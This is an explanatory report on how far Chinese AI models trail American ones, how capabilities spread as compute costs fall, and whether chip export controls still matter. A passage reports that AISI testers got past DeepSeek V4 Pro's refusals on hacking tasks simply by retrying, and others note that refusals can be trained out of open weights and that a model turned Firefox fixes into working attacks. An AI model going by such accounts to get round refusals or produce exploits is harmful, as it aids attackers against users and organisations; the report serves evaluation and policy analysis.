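By November 2026 some reports predicted that the lag would grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is three times Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro but only a month more than CAISI's for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the size of the change depends on which estimate is the starting point. In the same month, the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, wrote that the American lead was already six to nine months.

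### What the compute gap would predict

Estimates of the compute gap vary as much as estimates of the lag. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. The gap between individual companies can be smaller. Parrack assumes that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, although Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

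A compute gap implies a certain lag if we know how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would match the leader's model after about 6.5 months, and one with ten times less would match it after 12 months. Published methods and public text seem to provide something closer to a twofold fall each year, at which the lags would be 22 and 40 months.

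The measured lags of three to eight months are much shorter than the last two figures, so either followers are getting help from something besides published methods and public text, or leaders put a smaller share of their compute into the models they release. The close match between a 3.5-fold gap and a 6.5-month lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho based his tenfold rate partly on the same kinds of models.

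Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, the leading American model eight months before V4 Pro's release, gives a rough check on earlier estimates of catch-up progress. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If the two models are equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level fell almost sevenfold in eight and a half months, or about 15-fold a year. That is within the range of the earlier estimates.

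A follower whose model scores about as well as a leader's may still be unable to serve as many users, and a lag measured in months leaves out this difference. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions in July because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication that summarized a *South China Morning Post* article.

### What keeps the lag steady?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho tentatively attributes the steady lag to compute. He thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, so neither has the gap in capabilities. He expects little narrowing over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold China back. The lag could grow if leaders use their own models to speed up research. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has suggested that it may already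 be growing.

The lag could also stay steady if distillation made up for a growing compute gap, or if the leaders' unpublished methods always reached followers after a few months. A follower that trains on the outputs of each new rival model may stay about the same distance behind because its progress depends on the leader's release dates. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't consider distillation the only explanation.

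Researchers could separate these causes only if one changed while the others stayed the same. Late 2026 is a poor test because the pressure on chips and the crackdown on distillation came at the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which one caused it.

### If the leaders slowed down

After several safety incidents in 2026, technology leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack defines this as deliberately running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute used for it, while people continue to use AI. One worry is that Chinese developers would overtake them.

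tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the present lag matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

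If Chinese progress were entirely homegrown, a Chinese developer six months behind would catch up after a six-month American pause. If that progress depended entirely on new American models, the developer would slow down too and might never overtake its American rivals. *America First*, in mtslive, argues that slowing American models alone might therefore be enough to slow progress worldwide. The essay calls this speculation, because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's capability comes from American ones.

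Parrack's case for pacing relies more on compute than on distillation. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. But an American company with that advantage could match a Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. This only works if the company can protect its results, since a rival that steals a model's weights could erase the lead immediately.

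The period after GPT-4 provides some evidence about whether followers keep improving when the leaders' public models stall. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's next releases, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were mainly cheaper and faster, and the frontier rose little. Open-weight models kept improving, and in December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on the study's tests, just behind GPT-4o's 95.5. But the followers still had plenty of older progress to catch up on, and OpenAI had meanwhile been developing o1, which it previewed three months before V3 came out. The episode is therefore better evidence about what happens when leaders pause releases of stronger models than about what happens when they pause research.

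## Who gains a capability once it becomes cheap to reproduce?

Large companies usually match a leader's scores within three to eight months. After that, the cost of reproducing the same capability keeps falling, so smaller and smaller organisations can afford it. A simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicts that a capability can spread widely while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

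### How both can happen at once

The model turns money into performance in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. Together, these improvements can cut costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

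These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper over time, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget buys, which helps the biggest spenders too (the performance effect).

The table below shows a capability that at first needs 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming a starting price of $2.2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the earlier H800 example. Each entry is the compute a developer would have needed at the start to get the same performance.

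| Training budget | At the start | After a 100-fold gain | After a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| $2.2 million | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| $22,000 | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

At the start, only the richest developer has the capability. After a 100-fold gain, the developer with $2.2 million has it too, but the richest one now performs as if it had 10²⁸ FLOP. Its compute advantage over the others has not changed.

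### How long does a hundredfold fall take?

The earlier formula for the lag implied by a compute gap also gives this time, with the gap set to 100. Most estimates from released models lie between 3× and 60× a year, while published methods and public text alone seem to give about 2×. Cheaper chips are a separate factor. According to Pilz and colleagues, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, or 1.41× a year. If that continues, the dollar cost will fall faster than the compute required.

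| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until compute falls 100-fold | Years until cost falls 100-fold | Years until cost falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Actual training costs fit the rows with slower rates better. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by about 2.5× a year over seven years, including the effect of cheaper chips. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall of about 3.2× a year. The faster rates mostly come from short periods, so extending them to a 10,000-fold fall is speculative. All these costs cover only the final training run.

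### What would break the pattern?

Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that every developer spends a constant amount, benefits equally from better methods, and uses only AI models it has trained itself. They also discuss what happens when these assumptions fail.

Leading developers have increased their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Rising budgets and secret methods both widen the leaders' advantage.

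A ceiling on useful performance would narrow the gap between developers. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth very little. If compute beyond 10²⁶ FLOP didn't make a model more useful, all three developers in the first table would end up with equally useful models. A ceiling can also apply to one task while performance on others keeps improving. A criminal who only needs a convincing scam email probably gains little from a better model, but in financial trading, even a slightly better model than everyone else's can be very profitable.

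The model may also overstate the performance effect. It assumes that whatever makes an old capability cheaper also advances the frontier, but distillation helps followers without taking anyone past the best existing AI model. If distillation explains much of the fall in required compute, followers should gain on the leaders unless the leaders increase their spending.

Large developers don't always discover a dangerous capability first. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Specialised biology models like it could be misused even if they were never expensive to train.

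### Rivals, states, small firms and criminals

A rival company can pay for its own training run and has a commercial reason to do so. It wants a broadly useful product, so it has to match the leader across many tasks and keep up with each new release.

A state can fund a national developer, or its spies can try to steal a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get the finished model without having to train it and could remove its safeguards.

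A small firm usually needs a model for a few tasks, such as drafting contracts or summarising medical notes. A criminal group may have even narrower needs, and it doesn't need a model near the frontier if its victims have weak defences. Neither is likely to train a large model from scratch, even if the cost falls a hundredfold.

People can adapt a model with open weights using comparatively little further training, so they don't have to train one from scratch. Bengio and colleagues point out that this lets people tailor models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own computers. But nobody can recall copies of published weights, and a user can train away a model's refusals.

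When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this just by retrying a few times. One long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $46 with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus, but V4 Pro did not. The simulated network had no active defenders, so we can't infer from these figures what a successful attack on a real company would cost.

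How long a small firm or a criminal group waits for a new capability therefore depends much less on training costs than on when someone publishes the weights of a good model. Recently, that has happened about four to seven months after the release of comparable closed models. The tables above suggest that these groups would have to wait years before they could afford the training themselves. If the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models stopped, these groups would wait much longer for new capabilities, though they would keep the models they already had.

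### How soon does it run on a gaming computer?

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up roughly 1,500 gigabytes when compressed to about half a byte each, a common level. That is as much memory as 47 top gaming graphics cards have. A small group could rent that capacity, but the provider might notice what the group was doing.

Epoch AI has estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a single gaming graphics card. Its latest figures date from August 2025 and use Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold a compressed model of up to 40 billion parameters, after leaving room for the text being processed and other software. It compared the best open-weight models within that limit with the best models of any kind over time.

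| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (which answers people prefer) | 12.4 months |

A 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

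The practical lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, and the lag is almost twice as long on LM Arena, where people judge the answers. The 40-billion-parameter limit also assumes fairly short texts. Reasoning models can generate 20,000 tokens per answer, and storing that much text would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

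Newer results suggest that small models kept improving in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is within Epoch AI's size limit, outscored the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on the Intelligence Index.

Larger personal computers can do more. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the period. The best model's score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable in any clear sense. The laptop can run the 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, only in a heavily compressed form, which usually lowers quality.

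### Using the time before a capability spreads

If a capability will eventually become available to almost anyone, the time before then is valuable. Pilz and colleagues call this time the "critical period", when a few developers know what a new model can do and most criminals can't yet use it.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should strengthen defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time before a capability becomes cheap to reproduce. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

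Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed capability. A government can watch the frontier by focusing on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to control a fixed capability that more people can reach every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

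Toner suggests using the buffer to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, and to build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Against biological attacks, she lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Most of them would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

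*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting access to a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper proposes reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that controls on access are brittle. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could expose a country that has relied on keeping models scarce. They also point to fuzzers, programs that find security flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Both attackers and software maintainers could download them for free, and fuzzers became a standard defensive tool.

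### The case for slowing the spread

Preparing defences and delaying access can work together. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for some months or years, because this lengthens the buffer, but she opposes making permanent denial the main strategy. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, likewise think it may sometimes make sense for governments to "buy time".

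The case for delay is strongest where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a toxic agent for which even a much better model might not find a cure. They argue that governments may need to limit the development and spread of such capabilities, and should prepare ways to do so before knowing whether they will need them.

Delay affects some groups much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that keeps a dangerous model private while other groups look for substitutes. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is:

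e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which a group finds a substitute. Commey starts by assuming a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as states, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, the sophisticated attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders have a 50% chance. For opportunistic criminals, the chance is close to 100% because they have almost no other way to get the capability.

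On these numbers, withholding the model hinders opportunistic criminals most and states least, with defenders in between. Commey chose the rates rather than measuring them, and he doesn't conclude that developers should release such models. The best policy depends on how much harm the opportunistic criminals would do with the model and how much good the extra defenders would do.

### Can defenders move fast enough?

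A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before everyone else. This only works if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the probability of that is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

T is the length of the head start in years, and μ is the rate at which defenders finish. With a six-month head start and sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95), defenders who need one month on average succeed 93% of the time. The success rate falls to 52% for those who need six months and 32% for those who need a year. These deployment times are invented, but they illustrate how the same head start can be enough for a software company and too short for a hospital.

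The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open weights who makes the same point, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who heads the open-model host Hugging Face, replies that defenders use these models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach.

Even fixing a flaw can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before users receive the update, so anyone can study the correction to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws sooner is therefore not enough to protect users if updates still reach them slowly.

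Leaders could use their better models, and more copies of them, to defend everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think this advantage is greatest against individuals and smallest against states, whose models may be close to the frontier. The advantage would also shrink if performance on the task had a ceiling.

The evidence on actual harm is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international group of scientists, describes a steep rise in AI misuse, particularly in cyberattacks, and links open-weight models to many incidents. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls showed no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Both findings could be right, because the polls cover only three months and would miss many attacks on companies.

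Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits it to human misuse, because she is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Governments have so far made little use of the time they have. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether most protective measures work against AI-enabled harm, and the industry-linked funding commitments they describe are only in the tens of millions of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for part of the delay. Strengthening defences requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies by order.

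## Do chip export controls still matter if the methods are public?

Chip export controls are one way a government can delay the spread of a capability, even when the methods are public, because they restrict the compute a follower still needs. But if better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, a country with few chips may eventually develop it anyway.

### The controls since 2022

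The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its best chip, the H100, but complied with the rules because its connections to other chips were slower. A year later, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted the H800 too, through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that since November 2023 suppliers have also needed a licence to sell such chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Other rules cover chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence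 Diffusion*, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

The United States then loosened its policy towards China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began to review each application separately (BIS, 2026). The change applies to chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The United States still doesn't allow sales of its most advanced chips to China.

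The Commerce Department approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer seem to have reached the mainland. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July. The Chinese government let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

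In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which includes these figures, also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is only 80,000 chips, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong were not counted in that quarter's sales or the reported 600,000 is too high.

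### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies also had a legal way around the limits on shipments. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia if someone else owned them.

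An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this exception. It came days after renewed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS (2026) issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

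*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Compute counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. Data centres that already provided this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

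At 15,800 per chip, the threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and a cluster just below the threshold would need about five months for the same run. The rule therefore allows experiments and modest models, but makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier-scale run without a licence.

The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share data and work together. A Chinese company might still try to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for pre-training, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work well for small experiments or answering customers' questions.

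The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are also exempt.

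Enforcing the rule may be harder than writing it. Officials need to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published before the November rule, notes that export controls alone provide none of these abilities. The rule creates a legal duty for suppliers, but that duty depends on what a supplier knows, and a customer can hide its parent company. One of the bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

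### The argument over DeepSeek

The current dispute over chip controls began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell 17%. The controls seemed to have failed if a Chinese company could match OpenAI's o1 on several tests with a base model that cost $5.6 million.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues that cheaper training makes controls more important. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a new method halves the cost. Amodei argues that companies will still spend the full $100 million, but on a better model, because better models are worth so much. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) makes the same point with an analogy to cars. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

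Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's costs were surprising. He assumed that training costs fall fourfold a year, and that V3's weaker performance accounted for another factor of two compared with year-old American models. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as those models. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so by his estimate V3 was on trend at best. Outsiders can't check his figure for Sonnet, because Anthropic has not published the exact cost.

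Supporters also argue that export controls take years to work. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, of the research organisation RAND, wrote in The Wire China that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first restrictions. It then trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the limits to hurt more as American companies moved to newer chips and China's stockpiles aged. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the lack of advanced chips as the company's main problem.

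Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, argues that a government can't put export controls on the algorithmic discovery that reasoning training depends on. He thinks chip controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score. But they can limit how many people a country's models serve, which he considers the main source of economic and military benefits.

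Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had argued two months earlier, in *Whack-a-Chip*, that better software was defeating the controls. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Tencent. According to its project notes, Tencent trained the model on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Among the tools that helped Tencent work within those limits were two published by American companies, a compact 16-bit number format from Google and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for splitting a large model across many chips.

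Other critics think the controls are counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may speed up China's progress by making its engineers use chips more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, reports the argument that the controls push China to build its own chip industry.

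Some participants in this debate have a direct stake in it. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the controls make it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying to sell the H200 there. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, openly wants the United States to dominate AI. The academics at Berkeley, the RAND researchers and Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, sell neither chips nor models, though RAND does much of its work for the US government.

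### How the arguments have held up

The two sides disagree even about how weak the H20 is. Gupta and colleagues write that it offers three quarters of the H100's performance, while Lin and Heim say its computational performance is 6.7 times worse. Lin and Heim's figure is the relevant one for pre-training, which depends heavily on arithmetic speed. The H20's advantage is its larger memory, 96 gigabytes compared with the usual 80, which helps most when a model is answering questions.

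At equal efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 as quickly as it did with 2,048 H800s. Tencent's model is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on H20s if it can buy enough of them, but much weaker evidence that software can make up for having fewer or slower chips.

The prediction that controls would gradually widen the gap has not clearly come true either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and most estimates from 2026 are between three and eight months. But the controls that supporters wanted were never fully in force. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips until November 2026, and BIS began to consider licences for H200 chips in January. Chinese developers could also train on the outputs of American models. Stricter controls might have produced a longer lag.

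Moonshot AI's suspension of new subscriptions in July, for lack of compute, gives some support to Ball's argument about serving users.

The critics were at least partly right about domestic supply. James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate China's market, and that Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused, because China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway. According to Hampton, it spent $48 billion on subsidies for the industry in 2024 alone. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. Lin and Heim cite reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies, the circuits at the heart of the chips, for Huawei.

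Amodei wrote in 2025 that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. In 2026, the Chinese government's import limits also kept a large number out. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong are six times the highest estimate of how many chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. If Beijing let them in, Chinese developers could have far more compute without any change in American policy.

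### Discovering a method and using it at scale

Critics of the controls expect Chinese researchers to discover efficient methods even with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing power such discoveries have needed. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours slowing AI progress for safety reasons, so he had no obvious reason to want to find that they needed very little.

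Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute for all the experiments in it and estimated the speed of the hardware. These are four of his examples, with the hardware converted into an equivalent number of H100s:

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
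|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Splits training across many chips | Negligible | 51 |

Barnett then asked whether researchers could have developed each of the 36 methods under strict computing limits. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a separate limit, the total number of operations used to train GPT-2. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries.

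Discovering these innovations took more compute than Barnett counted, because he included only the experiments in the original papers and left out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. His list also excludes post-training and anything that closed developers kept secret. The compute requirements are growing, and if the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute.

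Half of the innovations could also provide much more or less than half of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer, which its inventors developed on hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Using a method in a large model takes far more compute than discovering it. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about a million times as much compute as all the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer. Eight H800s would need about 40 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have invented half of the methods on Barnett's list, but they could not have trained V3 in a useful amount of time.

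Chip export controls can still limit how much a follower gains from a published method, especially if the method saves more compute in larger runs. The follower doesn't have to discover the method itself, but if the leader uses it too, publication alone does not close the compute gap.

Controls can still slow research when the leaders keep their methods secret, because a follower has to run the failed experiments that Barnett left out. Controls can also make a known idea hard to develop. Hampton describes a Chinese lab that was working on techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but lacked the computing power to apply them to videos longer than a few seconds.

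### Keeping a rival behind, or below a fixed level

Hampton points out that the value of the controls depends on their purpose. A government may want its own developers to stay ahead of a rival, or it may want to stop the rival from ever reaching a particular capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

Export controls can aim to keep a rival behind the leader or to keep it from reaching a given level of capability. Efficient methods undermine the first aim less, because the leader can use them too. A lasting gap in compute can keep the rival behind, although distillation shortens the lag. The second aim gets harder every year as the compute needed to reach that level falls.

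The formula for the lag implied by a compute gap also gives a rough estimate of how long controls can delay a fixed capability. Suppose they reduce the compute that a country can put into its largest training run by some constant factor:

| Reduction in compute | Delay if requirements fall 2× a year | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
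| 5-fold | 28 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |

The 2× column roughly describes a follower with only published methods and public text. The 10× column is closer to a follower that also trains on a rival's outputs and only wants to match the rival's scores. Even a 10-fold reduction would delay the second follower by only a year.

Export controls may have reduced China's computing capacity by much less than a factor of 10. Estimates put total US capacity at seven to nine times China's, but some of that gap comes from higher spending by American companies and some from Beijing's import restrictions.

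Hampton's example of an absolute limit is the 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute above which President Biden ordered developers to report their models in 2023. Hampton thought that if this amount stands for a dangerous level of capability, China might reach the equivalent within a few years through better methods alone. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Better methods would close that gap in about three years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in about 18 months if they cut it tenfold a year.

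The Foundation for American Innovation supported chip controls but expected models at the 2024 frontier to spread "by default". It wanted governments to prepare defences against any dangerous abilities those models had. This view seems right for any fixed capability. Controls can delay access by months or perhaps a few years, but they can't prevent it permanently while methods keep improving.

Controls are better suited to keeping a rival behind. Current evidence suggests they can preserve a lead of months and let a country support more users and AI agents than its rival. The lead would last only as long as the compute gap did, so officials would have to keep updating the rules as chips improved. Amodei hopes that a temporary lead could become permanent if AI systems help their developers build even better ones, but nobody has shown that this will happen.

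### What smuggled and rented chips change

All these estimates depend on how much computing power Chinese developers have. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s, H800s and H20s, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. He argues that any H100s would almost certainly have been smuggled, because the controls had always covered them. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

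If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips, it had about 24 times as many as it used for V3's final run. This would barely affect the estimate of V3's training compute, which is based on the model's size and the number of training tokens. Anyone can check the size from the published weights, but the token count is DeepSeek's own figure.

But if DeepSeek had the extra chips, they may have helped it find its efficient methods, because a company with 50,000 chips can run far more experiments than one with 2,048. V3 would then be weaker evidence that clever researchers can manage without many chips, and stronger evidence that the early controls had gaps.

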